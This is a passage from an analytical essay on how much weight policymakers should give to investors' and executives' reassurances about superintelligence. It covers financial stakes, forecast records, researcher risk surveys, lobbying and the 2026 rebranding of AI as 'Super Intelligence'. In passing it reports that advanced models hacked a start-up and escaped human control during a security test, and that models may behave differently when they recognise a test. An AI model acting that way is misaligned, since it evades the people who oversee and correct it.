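By October 2026 SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owned roughly 13 per cent of it. Constantin reports that the final $10 billion came from the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record. Such bonds pay more interest because lenders see a higher risk of default. SoftBank must repay this debt whatever happens to OpenAI. In a July interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk described OpenAI as an $800 billion company. At that price SoftBank's share would be worth about $104 billion, and each 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost SoftBank about $1 billion. SoftBank could lose far more if governments decided that superintelligence was too dangerous to build.

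None of this shows that Son is insincere. People who expect AI to go well are more likely to invest in it, and he was already calling AI a partner in 2017. The trouble is that a listener should expect to hear reassurance from someone in his position whether or not it is true. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds of safety afterwards = odds before × P(statement | safe) / P(statement | not safe)

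The table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AI will be safe | Chance of hearing it if not | Confidence in safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor reassures | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A disinterested expert reassures | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| An investor warns | 5% | 20% | 20% |

An investor's warning persuades listeners far more than an investor's reassurance, which hardly persuades them at all, because the warning goes against the investor's own interest. By this test, Son's warning in Kyoto about superintelligence in the wrong hands deserves more attention than anything he said in Seoul. Agreement among five leaders also adds little if all five have money in the same few companies.

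However, a speaker's financial interest has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. The technology journalist Carl Franzen says that he is not an AI researcher and has taken no money from generative AI companies. His *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. This is much the same argument as Son's remark that AI is not "that foolish", and it has the same gap. Son's shareholding makes the argument neither better nor worse, so a listener who has checked the reasoning can disregard who offered it.

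### The interests behind warnings

Critics of the warnings are right to apply the same test. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and it may want rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

The suspicion fits some speakers better than others. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI. Franzen reports that he thought AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Two months earlier, Musk had described Anthropic as the current leader, and the leader has the most to gain if everyone slows down and keeps their current rank. But slowing down would also cost Anthropic sales, so it has self-interested reasons both for and against a slowdown. Musk has proposed that leading companies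 review one another's models before release, with the government as a last resort (Fortune, 2026). That would give a company that was behind an early look at what its rivals had built.

Warnings from employees about their own employers are harder to attribute to self-interest. Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", and he gave up his job to make his. But his post also brought him an audience, with 24 million views within about two days, and safety researchers benefit when people think safety research is important. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a book to sell. These interests still matter, though they are much smaller than SoftBank's.

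Ideology, like money, can bias people. Isabelle Kohout, who has spent years building and researching AI, argues in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026) that the industry's contradictions make more sense once you understand the ideologies behind them. People who have expected superintelligence for most of their careers may find both paradise and extinction easier to believe in than an outcome in between. If so, listeners should give less weight to the word of both the enthusiasts and the alarmed, and still check both sides' arguments step by step.

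### Musk's change of mood

A leader's consistency should count only if they would have changed their mind for a good reason. Paul Christiano has argued against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI might care enough about people to spare them. In September 2026, he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). AI models had attacked real targets during tests that summer, which was new evidence for such a change.

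In the Economist interview, Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten, because chimpanzees are not in charge of people and the gap between AI and humans would be much larger. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent and had sounded worried. When she asked whether he had changed his view, he replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had come to a "philosophical conclusion to look on the bright side". She asked again whether he still held to 10 to 20 per cent, and he talked about the heat death of the universe.

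So Musk neither repeated nor withdrew the estimate. He cited no new finding about alignment and gave no reason to think the machines would be kinder than he had feared. He said that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that one could either be sad about it or "join the club". This may be a sensible way for him to live with the risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

He also said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is "incredible abundance". Even if that prediction is right, it doesn't support his conclusion. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has a 16.7 per cent chance of dying, which is inside Musk's old range. The most likely outcome is that they live, but whether they should pull the trigger depends on how bad the unlikely outcome is and what they would lose by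 waiting. And although no single person can stop AI, a president who hears that nothing can be done is one of the few people who might be able to do something together with others.

The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) notes that Musk recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test. He can't be blamed for ignoring news he hadn't heard. But in October, on Walter Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*, he took much the same line. He said that the threat to human survival remained and that he had never denied it, but that taking part was more meaningful than watching and might give him some way to correct the technology's course.

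Musk's attitude had been moving this way for at least a year. He had already said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would want to be there to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). His stake in the industry has also grown, so he has had strong commercial reasons to lower his risk estimate in public, and he has not clearly done so. A listener should therefore discount his cheerfulness and take the estimate more seriously.

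On the podcast he offered another reason for optimism. He argued that a superintelligence might absorb hostility if the writing that models learn from is full of stories in which intelligent machines destroy humanity, so the technology industry should offer more hopeful stories. Anthropic's training experiments with stories about admirable AIs give this some support. But this argument makes hopeful talk even weaker as testimony, because a person who believes that optimism helps to make AI safe has a reason to sound optimistic however dangerous they think AI is.

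Sam Altman's record has a similar gap. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says reducing that risk "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has recently written in milder terms about tools that elevate people, but he does not explain there what, if anything, has made extinction less likely since 2023.

### Good forecasts of the wrong thing

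Leaders do best on track record, at least on the pace of progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, were among the least accurate. They and the general public expected too little progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

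Some forecasts badly underestimated AI's progress. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but it did so in 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September.

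AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less flattering. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by August, four had missed, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. A third miss was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would become obsolete, so people who issue warnings get dates wrong too. The two scorecards can be reconciled fairly easily, because the ledger marks a prediction wrong if it misses its deadline, whereas Todd considers how late it was. The ledger's five forecasts are also a very small sample, chosen for the attention they drew. Todd is not a neutral judge either, having co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, but his figures for what happened are hard to dispute.

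Being right about AI's abilities doesn't show that a leader is probably right about its character, because the two forecasts rest on different kinds of evidence. Ability has risen along fairly steady trends that anyone can plot, each new model shows within months whether the last forecast was right, and company leaders can help their own predictions come true by buying more chips. There is no trend to extend for the motives of a superintelligence, because no superintelligence has ever existed. Today's models provide some clues, but they can behave differently when they recognise a test. And if a forecast that superintelligence will be gentle turns out to be wrong, nobody may survive to correct it.

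Son's career illustrates the difference. He was right about broadband, and his early investment in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba was one of the most profitable ever made. He also put billions of dollars into the office-rental company WeWork, which went bankrupt in 2023. He admitted that he had overlooked the faults of its founder, Adam Neumann, whom he had met many times.

The leaders' good record may even be a reason for more concern. If Todd's rule can be extended to Son's guess of about two years, superintelligence would arrive in two to six years, which leaves little time to solve alignment.

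### What AI researchers expect

A listener who doubts the leaders can consult the views of the much larger group of people who do AI research. The best-documented large survey of these researchers is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts. The group wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading venues. It reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent.

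In one question, participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant saw one of three versions at random, one of which added "within the next 100 years". The median answer was 5 per cent for two versions and 10 per cent for the other. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

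Of those contacted, 85 per cent did not answer, and worried researchers might have been keener to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 per cent of people who started the survey finished it. Most convincingly, respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5 per cent. The survey's leader wrote this defence, so she has an interest in it, but anyone can use the numbers. Even if every researcher who ignored the survey would have answered below 10 per cent, about 6 to 8 per cent of everyone contacted would still have given 10 per cent or more (0.15 × 0.38 and 0.15 × 0.51).

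These researchers are not reliable forecasters, as their guess about mathematics shows, and AI Impacts advises treating their answers as rough estimates. The answers are useful mainly because they disprove the idea that people who understand AI are not worried. A newer survey also suggests that researchers are worried. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). But this is an opinion about policy, and someone could hold it because of job losses or misuse without expecting extinction.

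### Individual estimates

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, among other reports). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high". At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, who argued that AI has no drive to dominate, has put the chance below 0.01 per cent, less than that of an asteroid wiping people out. He is one of the most distinguished researchers in the field, though alignment is not his speciality, and he has since founded his own AI company.

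| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Median researcher, 2023 survey | 5% or 10% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Elon Musk, before 2026 | 10–20% | Annihilation |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | One journalist's chance of being killed by AI |

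The man who recommends enjoying the ride nevertheless gave a higher figure than the typical researcher. The figures are also hard to compare directly, because the survey's 5 per cent covers a century and Hubinger's 10 per cent covers a decade. If the risk were the same every year, the survey's figure would be about 0.05 per cent a year and Hubinger's about 1 per cent, which is about 20 times as high rather than twice.

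Kraus (2025) reports Yudkowsky's figure in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* but considers such confidence premature. Nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or what will happen before superintelligence arrives. Kraus adds that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory", which seems right, because a listener needs much more confidence to relax than to worry.

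Suppose a president thinks that either LeCun or Hubinger has the right number, and that LeCun is nine times as likely to be the one. Taking their figures as 0.01 and 10 per cent, the president should put the risk of extinction at

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%.

To lower the probability to a tenth of a per cent, the president would have to think LeCun about 110 times as likely to be right. Only extraordinarily good testimony would justify that, and an investor's word, which raised even odds to just 53 per cent in the earlier example, is far too weak.

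## How the reassurances reach policymakers

Weak testimony can still shape policy if officials hear it often, from people they admire, with nobody there to object. Industry leaders reach officials through private meetings, hearings, government jobs, lobbying and campaign money, and perhaps through the words governments use for the technology. Reporters have documented cases of each, but it is much harder to show that any of them changed a decision.

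An official can be exposed to a claim without being influenced by it, because they might have acted the same way had they never heard it. Showing influence requires a comparison, such as a similar official who never heard the claim, and such comparisons are rarely available in politics.

Interviews with insiders give a rough idea of which routes matter. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts how the industry influences AI policy in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, the funding and steering of academics in 10, control over information in 9, and officials' deference to high-status people and influence over the media in 7 each. The experts worried mainly that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities.

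These are the opinions of a small group, not measurements, but the emphasis on agenda-setting seems right for reassurances. A president who believes that a superintelligence will be fond of people may never ask for a plan to control it.

### Meetings with heads of government

Masayoshi Son advised President Lee at a meeting in Seoul to move beyond controlling AI, but there is little sign that the advice influenced policy. South Korea's National Assembly had passed a framework law on AI in December 2024, with safety duties for developers of the largest models. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, seven weeks after the meeting. Lee's government held off on fines for at least a year but kept the law.

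The executives more plausibly influenced policy at a British meeting, where they brought warnings. On 24 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. His office afterwards listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two months earlier, his government had published a white paper promising a "pro-innovation approach". By November, Sunak had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and announced what became the AI Security Institute. The executives may have helped to change his mind, but Geoffrey Hinton had also left Google that spring to warn about AI, and thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

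The order of events can also mislead about who influenced a policy. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), he signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". He had announced the new name at the United Nations a week earlier, so the name did not come from the lunch.

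### Altman before the Senate

Reassurances given at a hearing are on the record, and a critic testifying alongside may be able to challenge them. On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world".

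He returned to the Senate two years later, before a different committee.

| | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Commerce, science and transportation |
| Subject | Rules for AI | "Winning the AI Race" |
| Approval before release | Proposed an agency to license the most capable models | Said heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
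| What he asked for | Licences, safety standards and independent audits | Infrastructure and one light-touch federal framework |

The two positions can be partly reconciled. In 2025 Altman was answering a question from the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, about "heavy-handed" rules like Europe's, and someone could reject those and still want licences for a few very powerful systems. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman had proposed licensing himself. His 2025 argument was about keeping America's lead over China and did not depend on superintelligence being kind.

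Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025 had little visible effect on Congress. It did not create the agency he asked for in 2023. Less than two months after the 2025 hearing, senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although he had told them that companies would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules. These results suggest that an executive's testimony is not enough by itself to move Congress.

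### Industry figures inside government

Appointees can do more than witnesses because they may write the policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company was pulling away from the others towards a godlike superintelligence. This is a fifth kind of reassurance, which holds that the dangerous system is not coming, or at least not as suddenly as people feared.

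By then Sacks had signed the introduction to the administration's AI Action Plan with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Marco Rubio. *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) records that Trump announced the plan at an event hosted by the Hill & Valley Forum and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Kratsios had been a senior executive at Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, is now Meta's chief AI officer. Bae Kyung-hoon, one of the South Korean ministers who heard Son in Seoul, had run LG's AI research laboratory until 2025.

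These careers show how easily appointees could bring the industry's assumptions into government, but not what any appointee believes about superintelligence. Governments also need people who understand AI, and most such people have worked in the industry. Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, helped Sunak organise the 2023 summit and warned that within two years AI could be dangerous enough to kill many people. He later wrote Britain's plan for economic growth through AI.

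Seats on advisory councils appear to matter less. In April 2024 Altman, Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the heads of Google and Microsoft joined a board advising the US Department of Homeland Security on AI safety. In January 2025 the incoming administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. American lobbyists have to disclose their fees and the bills they discuss, but not what they say, so the records don't show how often lobbyists tell congressional aides that superintelligence will be safe.

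In Europe, one such argument became public, which is rare. In June 2023 TIME published a document that OpenAI had given European officials the previous year, in which the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The European Parliament's later draft of the AI Act left out earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything from the Seoul meeting, because OpenAI asked for something specific and the draft changed in that direction. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied on the same point, and the reassurance was about GPT-3, not superintelligence.

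A similar change in Washington is harder to interpret. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging AI developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers would presumably prefer the shorter period, but that does not show they brought about the change. Officials who wanted American companies to release models quickly would have had their own reason to shorten it.

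Campaign money is easier to trace. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future was starting with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm of Marc Andreessen, who had compared AI to a toaster. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards, so the industry was funding both sides, though not equally.

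The industry's groups did poorly in November's midterm elections despite their spending, while groups favouring safety did well, according to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Donors may still influence politicians who win without their help, since a candidate who fears hostile advertising may keep quiet about AI, and election results don't show how many did.

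### When the White House began to write "SI"

Trump's search for a new name took more than a year. The dates in this table come from Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

| Date | What Trump did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Said he could not stand the word "artificial" and wanted another name |
| December 2025 | Suggested "supreme intelligence" |
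| 19 September 2026 | Polled his followers on "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" |
| 22 September 2026 | Announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations |
| 29 September 2026 | Ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" |

The change was abrupt. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed in June 2026, uses the old term throughout its opening section. After the UN speech, a State Department official told diplomats to change every reference in American documents and positions. The White House now applies the new name even to earlier work. Its page *Lead the World in SI* lists the 2025 AI Action Plan among Trump's achievements as "America's SI Action Plan".

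The official reason for renaming AI is that "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. Trump has also said "artificial" made it sound fake. Journalists suggest other motives. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, connects the renaming with leaders' fears that a public backlash would hold back AI and data centres. Hendrix thinks the renaming reflects Trump's wish to look dominant.

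The backlash is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Trump had complained about the name 14 months earlier, but it might explain why he acted when he did. The dates also don't show whether he got the word "superintelligence" from the industry. Meta had been using it for some time, and Huang was one of the new name's keenest promoters. But Trump tried three other grand adjectives first, which suggests he was more likely choosing a brand than repeating what an executive had told him.

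After the order, the government mostly influenced the companies, rather than the other way around. Hendrix reports that Elon Musk said he would rename his AI unit SpaceXSI, and that Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call. Some company representatives told Lawler that they would say "SI" to the government, while others did not expect the term to catch on elsewhere.

On the day Trump signed the order, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes their signatures as part of the order, but *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Lawler and Compton, 2026) treats the accord as a separate document. According to Political Wire, Deadline reported that Trump praised the accord as a "morally binding" pact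 for self-regulation. Courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, so the public has to rely on the companies to keep it.

### One name for two things

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had. US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition covers even an email filter. Superintelligences in the usual sense would be a tiny part of the category, and none exist so far.

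This makes a bad argument easy to miss:

1. Hospitals and schools have used SI for years without a catastrophe.
2. So SI is safe.

The first line is true if SI means any AI, but the conclusion is reassuring only if SI means superintelligence. An audience can confuse the two meanings even if the official doesn't intend it. The name could also make people nervous about software that only sorts their post.

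Stanciuc reports that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, a deadline that would have fallen at the end of November. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published on 6 December, still gives the old definition. Giella also found agencies mixing the terms "Super Intelligence" and "AI". In one announcement about "Super Intelligence" for science, half of the 12 Energy Department projects had "AI" in their names.

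Some politicians refused the change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would not use "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model at or near superintelligence. That would preserve the distinction between AI and superintelligence, which lawmakers need if they want to regulate only one of them.

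### What 17 countries endorsed in Kyoto

The new vocabulary reached an international document within a week. On 4 October 2026 Kratsios launched the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, at the forum where Son called superintelligence in the wrong hands dangerous. Constantin reports that the declaration never uses the words "artificial intelligence". IANS reports in *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, but not India.

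The declaration has three parts. In the first, the countries support varied ways of funding research, such as long grants, rapid grants and prizes, and the study of which ones work. In the second, they recognise that SI is already speeding up research and promise to widen scientists' access to SI tools, data and computing power. The third is about training and supporting young researchers. The declaration is about using current AI in science and doesn't commit anyone to a view of how a superintelligence would treat people.

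The one-page text commits them to very little else. In *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold*, Curry (2026) calls it sensible but rather innocuous and finds no specific commitments in it. The objections have been about other matters. In *Vitenskapsakademiet ber Norge stå opp mot omstridt Trump-initiativ*, Rønning (2026) reports that German researchers fear losing university funding, more political control and less academic freedom. Norway's government had not decided whether to join.

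At least one signatory, South Korea, endorsed the American term in the declaration without adopting it at home. When Bae described the declaration and South Korea's plans, the Korean news site inews24 reported him as speaking of "AI" throughout.

### Experiments on words and stories

Experiments can separate exposure from influence because researchers decide at random who hears what. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, described automated decision systems to 397 people in one study and 622 in another, changing only the name. The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how they evaluated them, including how much they trusted them. The studies did not include the term "super intelligence".

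A YouGov poll that Lawler cites suggests the new label may not work as intended. In the week of the order, 53 per cent of respondents preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence". The poll does not rule out an effect, because people can still respond to a word they dislike.

In a field experiment, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Emails containing either a narrative or expert information drew more engagement than neutral messages, and the narratives worked about as well as the expert information. The experiment measured engagement, such as clicks on links, rather than votes. Son's goldfish and Hinton's mother and baby are very short stories, which may be part of why people repeat them.

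Neither experiment tested a reassurance about superintelligence. Researchers could test one fairly cheaply by randomly dividing officials into four groups. One group would read that a superintelligence will care for people, another would read that China will build it first, a third would read both claims, and the last would read neither. Each official would say how strongly they supported a licensing law. If the first claim lowered support, that would be evidence that the reassurance influences officials. If it lowered support only when combined with the claim about China, the reassurance would matter mainly as an addition to the argument about national competition.

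### The argument that there is no choice

The argument that countries must keep up with their rivals may persuade policymakers more than any promise that superintelligence will be kind. On 1 June 2026 Masayoshi Son appeared beside France's president, Emmanuel Macron, to announce 5 gigawatts of data centres. Son said that people discuss whether AI is good or bad for humanity, but that a country that avoids it will be left behind. "There's no choice," he said, because the United States and China were going fast and everyone else had to as well. He called it a matter of national security. CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI impact* gives the investment as €75 billion, or up to $750 billion including chips and systems.

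Son mentioned the question of whether AI is good for humanity but left it unanswered, since he argued that a country has to hurry either way. This argument is very convenient for someone selling data centres. It probably did not win Macron over, however, because Macron already wanted the data centres before Son gave this speech. By Son's own account, Macron had asked him in April to invest and had given him two months to come up with an announcement.

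American policy is also based on competition. Hendrix quotes the Action Plan's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and Trump's remark that "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". In the June order, Trump attributes the country's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

Vice President JD Vance made a similar case on 14 September 2026, after a weekend of calls for a pause. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he acknowledged that AI has risks but felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them". He compared their request to a Trojan horse, but did not name a company or say what it hoped to gain. Asked about a pause, he did not endorse one, and said the government was concerned but wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China. *JD Vance rejects calls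 to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports him as saying that Americans "should not be scared".

Vance also criticised laboratories that build a "Frankenstein" and then ask for rules, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). The complaint is reasonable, but it leaves open what a government should do about such systems. Two weeks later, Vance argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

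Trump went further in a post reproduced in *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation* (sundance, 2026). He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX", and said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. This is a stronger reassurance than most executives offer, and it came from the government while some companies were asking for regulation. The episode does not fit a simple account in which the industry offers reassurances and politicians believe them.

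The argument from competition still needs some reassurance to work. Let *r* be the extra chance of catastrophe that a country causes by going fast, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance that going slowly would let a rival get ahead, and *L* the cost if one does. Going fast is worth it only if

*qL* > *rD*.

Suppose losing the race would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, and slowing down carries a 50 per cent chance of losing. Going fast is then worth it only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe (0.5 × 0.1). A leader who says there is no choice therefore assumes that the added risk is small, or that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

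The assumption might be right for a country like France acting alone, since much of the danger depends on what others build. But suppose five countries each add 2 points of risk by hurrying. Each has good reason to hurry, because 2 is less than 5, but together they add 10. If all five agreed to slow down and could check that the others had done so, none would fall behind, and the reason to hurry would largely disappear. Son's "no choice" describes a country that cannot make such an agreement, but heads of government could make one.

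### Politicians and executives who defend human control

Britain endorsed the Kyoto Vision, but eight weeks later its prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a position nearly opposite to Son's advice to Lee. On 30 November 2026 he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office set out his plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now the plan is a proposal to other governments.

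Some members of the US Congress are evidently not persuaded by the reassurances. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Giella reports, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again urged Congress to act.

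Executives also disagree in public. On 25 November Axios reported that some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Wang said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek, Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it carry out a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its report.

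Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic, so they had something to gain from the contrast. But Wang also made an argument that counts against the plans of his own company, Meta, which is among those trying to build a superintelligence. Giella quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. Wang concluded that leaders must not allow a "handover" of society to AI, whereas Son started from a similar gap in intelligence and concluded that governments should stop thinking about control.

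### Questions for someone who offers a reassurance

An official who hears one of these claims in a meeting could ask a few questions to learn how well it is supported, without having to settle the philosophy there.

1. By "superintelligence", do you mean the products you sell now or a system far beyond any human? What evidence about the first applies to the second?
2. Are you telling me that safety is possible, likely or assured? If likely, what is the chance that you are wrong?
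3. What will the system want, who gave it that goal, and how did they check that it would keep it in situations they had not tested?
4. Have your models deceived your staff or acted outside their instructions? Which outsiders have examined them, and can those people publish without your permission?
5. If you are mistaken, who will be able to switch the system off, and how do you know they will still be able to a year later?
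6. What would you have to see in a test to withdraw what you have just told me?
7. What do you want my government to do, or not do, because of this? How much would you gain if we did it?
8. Would you put the same statement in a share prospectus, where investors could sue you if it was misleading?
9. If your rivals agreed to slow down and we could verify it, would you slow down too? If not, what is your reason for hurrying?

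The official should ask people who bring warnings the same questions, adapted as needed, and invite a critic to hear the answers. In 2023, the senators learned Altman's greatest fear only because another witness pointed out that he had not told them.
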